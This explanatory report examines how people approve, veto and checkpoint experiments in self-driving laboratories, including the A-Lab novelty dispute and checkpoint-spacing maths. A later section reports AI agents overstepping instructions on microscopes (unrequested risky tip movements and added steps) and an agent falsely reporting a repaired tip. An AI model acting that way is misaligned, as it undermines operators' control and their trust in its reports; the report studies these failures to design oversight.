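As with a rejected proposal, the program has to store a veto or it will probably propose the same experiment again. Storing the veto as a yield of 0% would be worse than keeping no record, because the false result would distort predictions for similar conditions. With the correlation of 0.98 from the batch example, a false zero at 60 °C and 18 minutes would cut the predicted yield at 62 °C and 17.5 minutes from 56.5% to about 4%. The veto belongs in a separate record, whose form depends on the reason for the veto.

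| Reason for the veto | How the program stores it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A constraint on the whole region | When a safety officer changes it |
| No stock, or the reactor is booked | A temporary block | When the stock or reactor is available |
| The reviewer doubts it will work | A lower probability of acceptance nearby | Gradually, as results arrive |

After a veto, the program also has to fill the empty place in the queue, as it does when people approve only part of a batch. The replacement needs a new signature if people approve experiments singly or in batches, but not if it falls within approved campaign limits.

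#### How vetoes bias a search

Reviewers are likely to veto experiments with low predicted yields, but the optimizer chose many of these because their yields are uncertain and could be high. At 60 °C and 18 minutes, the model predicts a yield of 56%, give or take 12 points, so the chance of a yield above 70% is about 12%. At 85 °C and 9 minutes, it predicts 64%, give or take 2 points, so that chance is only about 0.1%. A reviewer who keeps vetoing uncertain experiments like the first removes most of the chances of a large improvement.

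The search will not correct a mistaken veto by itself. The program never measures the vetoed region, so its uncertainty there stays high. A model trained on the vetoes also predicts with increasing confidence that the reviewer will refuse experiments in that region.

One remedy is to reduce the influence of a reviewer's opinion as results accumulate. If π(x) is the estimated probability that the reviewer would accept x, the program can multiply the acquisition score by π(x)^(β/n), where n is the number of results so far and a larger β makes the opinion last longer. With π = 0.2 and β = 10, the multiplier is 0.20 after 10 results, 0.72 after 50 and 0.92 after 200. This formula must not be used for hazards, because running other experiments does not make a region safer.

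A laboratory can also test its reviewers' doubts. Alves and colleagues suggested giving reviewers some randomly chosen cases, and the same idea applies to vetoes. With the reviewer's agreement, the software could run one in ten of the experiments the reviewer doubted but did not consider hazardous. A half-hour run in the example costs about $30. If these runs do as well as the others, the vetoes are only narrowing the search. Near the end of the campaign, the software can also report the best remaining score in the vetoed region so the reviewer can decide whether to reopen it.

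### Supervising by stepping in

The Argonne advisor, which the University of Chicago helped build, prompts researchers to reconsider a campaign's strategy when performance declines, but leaves individual experiments to the program. Researchers decide whether and how to respond to a prompt. Dailing reports that the advisor's designers took the idea from software that helps investors trade stocks.

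Jie Xu, who led the team, argues that AI analyses data well but makes poor decisions when it has only a few data points, and that experienced researchers do better in those cases. The advisor does not yet learn from the researchers' choices, though the team wants a later version to do so. Leaving a prompt unanswered is fairly harmless here, because the campaign continues with its old strategy and nothing unapproved begins.

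At laboratories that run around the clock, people step in mostly to repair things. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab when a jammed rack, a spill or a missing ingredient stops the work. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

Fei and colleagues' figures imply roughly 280 errors in about 8,900 tasks over a year and a half, or one every two days. In about 70% of those cases, the task could continue after a retry or help from an operator. Three-quarters of the errors in grinding and X-raying were recoverable, compared with 15% of those in the box furnaces and none in weighing.

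These alerts cover mechanical trouble but not doubtful science. Sisson reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials in the A-Lab's 2023 paper were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

#### How often people interrupt AI agents

The best measurements of this kind of supervision come from software development. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its AI agents. New users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of its work steps, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also approved everything automatically in more of their sessions, more than 40% compared with about 20% for new users.

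Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions are not corrections. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about a third of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found a similar rate, with users interrupting 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, so most corrections came after the agent had finished. A programmer can usually still have the code rewritten then, but in a chemistry experiment the sample has already been used.

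In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They wanted the agent to check in at the kinds of points where they had seen agents go wrong. A laboratory can apply this by building a planned pause into any procedure that has failed before. It also has to check that its agent can be interrupted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented pause or stop mechanisms for 20 of 30 agents, and in five of the 30, users could not easily steer the agent until it had finished.

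### Can a veto window replace approval?

Under a veto window, an experiment runs after a set time unless someone stops it. In the running example, the program can submit each proposal when the previous run starts, which gives the reviewer 30 minutes to object. Suppose approval waits average ten minutes and follow an exponential distribution. The reviewer then decides within 30 minutes 95% of the time. If 2% of proposals are faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the proposals they read in time, a week looks like this:

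| Rule | Time | Experiments that run | Faulty ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until approved | Working hours | 97 | 0.8 |
| Waits until approved | Nights and weekends | 0 | 0 |
| Runs unless stopped | Working hours | 99 | 0.9 |
| Runs unless stopped | Nights and weekends | 236 | 4.7 |

During working hours, the veto window adds only two experiments a week, because submitting experiments early already avoids most of the delay. Nearly all of its advantage comes at night and on weekends. Nobody reviews those 236 experiments, so the campaign limits are their only safeguard. If the laboratory is willing to run them on that basis, it should approve the limits explicitly instead of counting silence as review.

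Existing laboratory software can proceed unless someone intervenes or wait for approval. Bluesky's queue runs to its end if nobody acts, though by default it stops after a failed plan. IvoryOS can run a workflow unattended or have it wait for approval. UniteLabs' *Human in the Loop* describes a step that waits for an operator and, by default, fails the run if nobody answers within an hour. The time limit prevents an endless wait, but a perishable sample may still be lost.

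A veto window is easier to defend if it counts only working hours. With a window of two working hours, a proposal submitted at 17:30 on Friday would run at 09:30 on Monday. But unless the instrument has other approved work, it would sit idle all weekend, as it would under ordinary approval.

The default when no one responds can depend on the type of step. Routine runs within approved limits can start without a response. Zhang and colleagues propose marking operations that have irreversible physical effects, so that the software can require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries. These operations should wait for a person's response, however long it takes, and the program should schedule them for hours when someone is there.

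A laboratory that relies on vetoes should also measure how quickly people respond. When people have to take over from an agent, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long they take to acknowledge the alert, how long it takes until someone is competently in control, and what the agent does in between. A laboratory could send a test alert at 03:00. If the student on call answers after 20 minutes and needs another 20 to log in and understand the problem, at least one more half-hour experiment will have started before anyone can stop it.

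## What each size of approval fails to catch

A reviewer can veto only what looks wrong at the time, and many errors can't be seen in a queued experiment. Some are visible only when a person sees the whole batch or plan, and others only in the results.

### Where each kind of error shows

A reviewer who checks each experiment can see a wrong recipe, such as the one for the Ginkgo plate that held only glucose and ribose. There seems to be no published case of a self-driving laboratory running a hazardous recipe that a reviewer would have stopped, though laboratories may not publish their accidents.

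A reviewer can spot duplicates, missing controls and confounded layouts only by looking at the whole batch. A layout is confounded if two causes vary together, for example if all the hot reactions sit at the edge of a plate, where liquid evaporates faster. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) about a case of duplicates in which the A-Lab at Berkeley had made several variants of the same compound with one element swapped for another, and its software counted each as a different material.

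Reviewers can see three problems in the campaign plan: a badly chosen measure of success, overspending, and experiments that are harmful only in combination. The A-Lab's test of whether a compound was new is an example of a badly chosen measure. The closest example of overspending is the Toronto campaign, where 12 of the 32 injections fell outside the approved budget.

Drift, measurement artefacts and misread results arise only once the instrument runs. The shifted backlight in the ethanol-and-detergent search is one example. Misreadings can also survive until publication. *Author Correction* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2019) corrected a paper on a synthesis robot guided by machine learning because one compound had been misidentified.

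| Where a person could see the error | Error | Documented laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Wrong recipe | Ginkgo plate with only glucose and ribose |
| Single experiment | Hazardous recipe | None found |
| Batch | Duplicates | Near-identical compounds at the A-Lab |
| Batch | Missing controls or confounded layout | None found |
| Campaign plan | Badly chosen measure of success | The A-Lab's test of novelty |
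| Campaign plan | Overspending | Toronto's 12 uncounted injections (a near case) |
| Campaign plan | Experiments harmful only together | None found |
| During or after the run | Drift or artefact | Shifted backlight |
| During or after the run | Misread result | The A-Lab's X-ray patterns; the synthesis robot's compound |

Someone who approves a campaign plan never sees the individual recipes, and someone who approves recipes one at a time may never see the layout. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single performance score can't distinguish a run the robot carried out badly from a poorly chosen one. Both lower the score, but they need different fixes.

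### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described 17 days in which the A-Lab tried to make compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. One model, trained on published syntheses, proposed up to five recipes for each target, and another chose the temperature.

Two more models identified the compounds in each powder from its X-ray pattern. A program then checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise an algorithm proposed another recipe. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in all, and the team reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

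Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to re-examine the data. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the campaign had found no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues mainly argue that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Two metals in a crystal may each occupy their own positions or, if the crystal is disordered, share positions at random. The database behind the A-Lab's targets lists only ordered crystals, but many real ones are disordered.

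One example is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal would give an extra X-ray peak near 21°, which the measured pattern lacks. The sample's repeating unit is 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. People had reground and reheated this sample by hand, but this did not prevent the error.

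Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes.

| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model matches the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

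Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from published images, and they don't claim that their own fits are final.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He had no doubt that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The formal correction came in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had refined every pattern by hand, confirming 36 compounds and finding four inconclusive. They also dropped one target that they had mistakenly included in the training data. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. (These are not the same 36 compounds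 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Such a powder can be an already known material by Leeman and colleagues' definition, so much of the dispute is now about the campaign's purpose. The two sides still disagree about how well the X-ray data support some identifications.

*Nature* has corrected the paper, but *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, still gives the original figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

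### Which approval would have caught it

Approving recipes one at a time would have achieved almost nothing. A chemist spending five minutes on each of the 353 recipes would have needed about 29 hours to read them all, and would have seen ordinary powders being heated in a furnace at reasonable temperatures.

A reviewer of the full target list had a better chance of catching the problem. Five targets were versions of one lead antimony oxide, each with some of the antimony replaced by a different metal (iron, indium, tin, zirconium or hafnium). Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

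The campaign plan was the best place to stop the error, because it set the tests for novelty and success. The team treated a compound as new if its database marked it "theoretical". Leeman and colleagues' error counts suggest that a thorough search could have flagged about 27 of the 36 compounds before the first run, because the same material or a disordered version of it was already known. The only problem with another eight was a poor fit, which nobody could have seen until the X-ray patterns arrived.

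Checking whether a compound is already known is harder than it sounds. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds, most of which did not form as predicted. They had screened out known compounds, mainly with the databases' own labels, but later found published reports of three of the compounds they had made. One of the three was in the main catalogue of known crystals but was still labelled theoretical in another database.

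They also used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. Of the ten targets that formed a disordered version, nine scored above 0.5, while the three new compounds scored 0.2 or less. A reviewer can run this kind of model over a target list before approving it, although the compounds tested here were metal alloys and similar compounds, not oxides and phosphates like the A-Lab's.

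A campaign approval could therefore have prevented most of the false claims, but only if the reviewer knew about disorder and had not designed the plan. Catching the remaining errors required someone to look at the results. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, so a chemist who refined the first day's patterns by hand would probably have noticed the poor fits with more than two weeks of the campaign left. The chemist could have done this without stopping the instruments.

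### Agents that depart from their instructions

An approval covers what an agent was told to do, which may differ from what it does. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 tasks on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by touch with a very fine tip. GPT-4o, which made the fewest errors of the four models tested, still went beyond its instructions. It made tip movements the team considered risky when asked only to change the cantilever, the small lever that carries the tip, and it added steps nobody had requested when asked to take an image and calculate friction.

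Mandal and colleagues call this overstepping "sleepwalking". They classed 15% of GPT-4o's results as failures to follow instructions, but some failures may be counted twice, because their error categories add up to more than the model's total error rate of 29%. At least one other model also overstepped.

Someone who approved the task "change the cantilever" would have had no reason to object. Only a person checking each command, or software that blocks commands outside the task, could have stopped the extra movements. Mandal and colleagues decided against human review because waiting for it would hold up the instrument, and instead kept the agent from reading the instructions for critical operations, such as aligning the laser.

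Later systems rely more on limits outside the agent. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes agents that run a microscope that images magnetic patterns. A fixed configuration caps each setting, step, wait and pulse, whatever the agent requests.

Newer models are also much more capable, and their reported failures look different. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents repair the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images individual atoms. The team blocked every command that changed the instrument unless the operator had enabled it. GPT-5.6 Sol restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes, and Claude Opus 5 restored another in 116, both without further human messages. A human expert confirmed both results.

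The agents did worse when they hadn't been told about a fault. In one run, the operator had secretly bent the tip. The agent first reported success, which the operator rejected, and later stopped without working out the cause. The operator couldn't restore the tip either. In another run, the motor that moves the tip had jammed, and the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal. Even after the operator explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

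Cheng and colleagues didn't count departures from instructions, so their runs don't show how much rarer such departures have become. Anthropic's 52 real cases of coding agents exceeding what the user wanted suggest that the problem persists. The microscope runs also show a failure that no limit on commands would catch, in which the agent follows its instructions but misunderstands the state of the equipment.

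### What a reviewer knows when signing

The main argument against approving a whole campaign is that the approval is based only on what people knew at the start. In the running example, the program has 100 yields by Wednesday at 10:00, but the approval is still based on what the reviewer knew on Monday morning. If the products have begun to clog the tubing at long residence times, the program's hard limits are the only safeguard.

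Someone approving the same experiments one at a time would have 99 results when deciding on the hundredth, but those results improve the decision only if the reviewer looks at them. The two false scores misled the ethanol-and-detergent search even though someone approved each increment. Most of Anthropic's testers let through a dangerous command that was directly in front of them, so few reviewers would probably go back through earlier data.

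Even a reviewer who checks every run may miss a slow change. Suppose the yield of a recipe falls by 0.1 percentage points per run while measurements vary by 2 points. Nobody could see the decline from one run to the next, but over 100 runs it adds up to 10 points. A reviewer who sees all 100 results together is more likely to notice it than one who reviews them one at a time.

Sometimes knowing the earlier results doesn't help a reviewer. Claude Opus 5 sent two identical voltage pulses through the microscope's tip, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it. A reviewer approving each pulse could not have predicted either outcome. The useful check was the image taken afterwards.

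### Familiarity and responsibility

Scientists who approve only campaigns may gradually lose touch with their own data. According to Sisson, the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, while people refine the machines and choose what to test. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects their judgment, but two of the cases above suggest that catching errors depends on that judgment. The microscope operator could reject the agent's false report by knowing what a good image looked like. Palgrave's and Schoop's groups could spot the A-Lab's errors because they analyse such patterns by hand.

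Signing off on individual proposals is a poor way to keep that skill, since a reviewer can approve them all week without opening a raw data file. Reviewers would do better to analyse a few randomly chosen runs from start to finish before looking at the software's answer. In *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, Le Cong, who wants people to stay in charge of AI in the laboratory, lists interpreting results among the scientist's own tasks.

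Responsibility also becomes less clear as each approval covers more experiments. When someone signs off on a single experiment, the record shows who allowed it. When a campaign goes wrong, the reviewer can say the limits were sound, the operator can say the instrument was working, and the data analyst can say the software chose the interpretation. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and counts moral responsibility among the things people still do better than machines.

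Good records help establish who did what. Liu and colleagues attribute each change to both the agent and the researcher who owns the session, and the agent can't delete records or alter the log of its own actions. Möller and colleagues give agents and operators separate credentials, and only an operator can take the equipment out of service. But a log can't show who should have noticed a problem. The errors that Leeman and colleagues found came from the choice of targets, the X-ray software and the claims in the paper, so a signature on each of the 353 recipes would have shown who approved the recipe but not who was responsible for the errors.

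Before a campaign starts, a laboratory can name who is responsible for the campaign's limits, who is responsible for the condition of the instruments, and who vouches for the results. Whoever vouches for the results should have to examine the raw data before anyone outside the laboratory hears of a discovery.

### Checkpoints inside a campaign

A laboratory can approve a campaign once and still schedule checkpoints, where a person reviews the results so far and decides whether to continue, amend or stop. The instrument can usually keep running during the review. In the Ginkgo campaign, people used informal checkpoints between rounds to change reagents and fix equipment.

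The right spacing depends on how much a fault would spoil before someone saw it. Suppose a checkpoint costs C, and each experiment has a small chance λ of starting a fault that ruins every later run, at a cost of c per run. With n experiments between checkpoints, a fault ruins n/2 runs on average before the next look, so the cost per experiment is

C/n + λ·c·n/2

This is lowest when

n = √(2C / (λ·c))

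If a checkpoint takes half an hour of the reviewer's time, C is $30. The table gives the best interval for cheap and expensive runs.

| Chance that a lasting fault starts | $30 lost per ruined run | $300 lost per ruined run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 experiments | Every 10 experiments | Every 3 |
| 1 in 200 | Every 20 | Every 6 |
| 1 in 800 | Every 40 | Every 13 |

Few laboratories know their fault rate, but because the formula takes a square root, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two. A reviewer who misses faults should check more often. If each checkpoint catches a fault 60% of the time, the interval falls from 20 to 13.

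In the running example, 20 half-hour experiments take ten hours, so the reviewer could check the results at the start and end of each working day. Between checks, 20 experiments would run by day and 28 by night. A campaign of 200 experiments from Monday to Friday would have eight checkpoints, which would take four hours of reading in total. Reading every proposal would take almost 17 hours.

The formula assumes that faults are equally likely at any time, but a mislabelled stock or a badly configured analysis program is present from the first run. The first checkpoint should therefore come early, perhaps after five experiments. Later ones should come just before the irreversible steps that have to wait for a person's response anyway.

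Software can trigger an extra checkpoint when results from a reference recipe drift or several results in a row fall far from the model's predictions. It can't be the only trigger, because the A-Lab's software accepted its own poor fits.

At each checkpoint, the reviewer needs to ask different questions from those on the approval page. The failures that Xu and colleagues distinguish suggest asking whether the instrument did what the program commanded, whether the results are leading to sensible choices, and whether the data support what the laboratory plans to claim. For the reactor, the reviewer could plot the reference yields in order, open the raw measurements of the best run and two random ones, and check where the last 20 experiments fell on the map of temperature and time.

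The last checkpoint comes after the final run, when the reviewer should first consider whether the result is something already known. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every claim of a new material against the unreacted ingredients and the known compounds that could have formed from them. For a reaction recipe, the final repeat runs should include a second kind of measurement if the first might not distinguish the product from something else.
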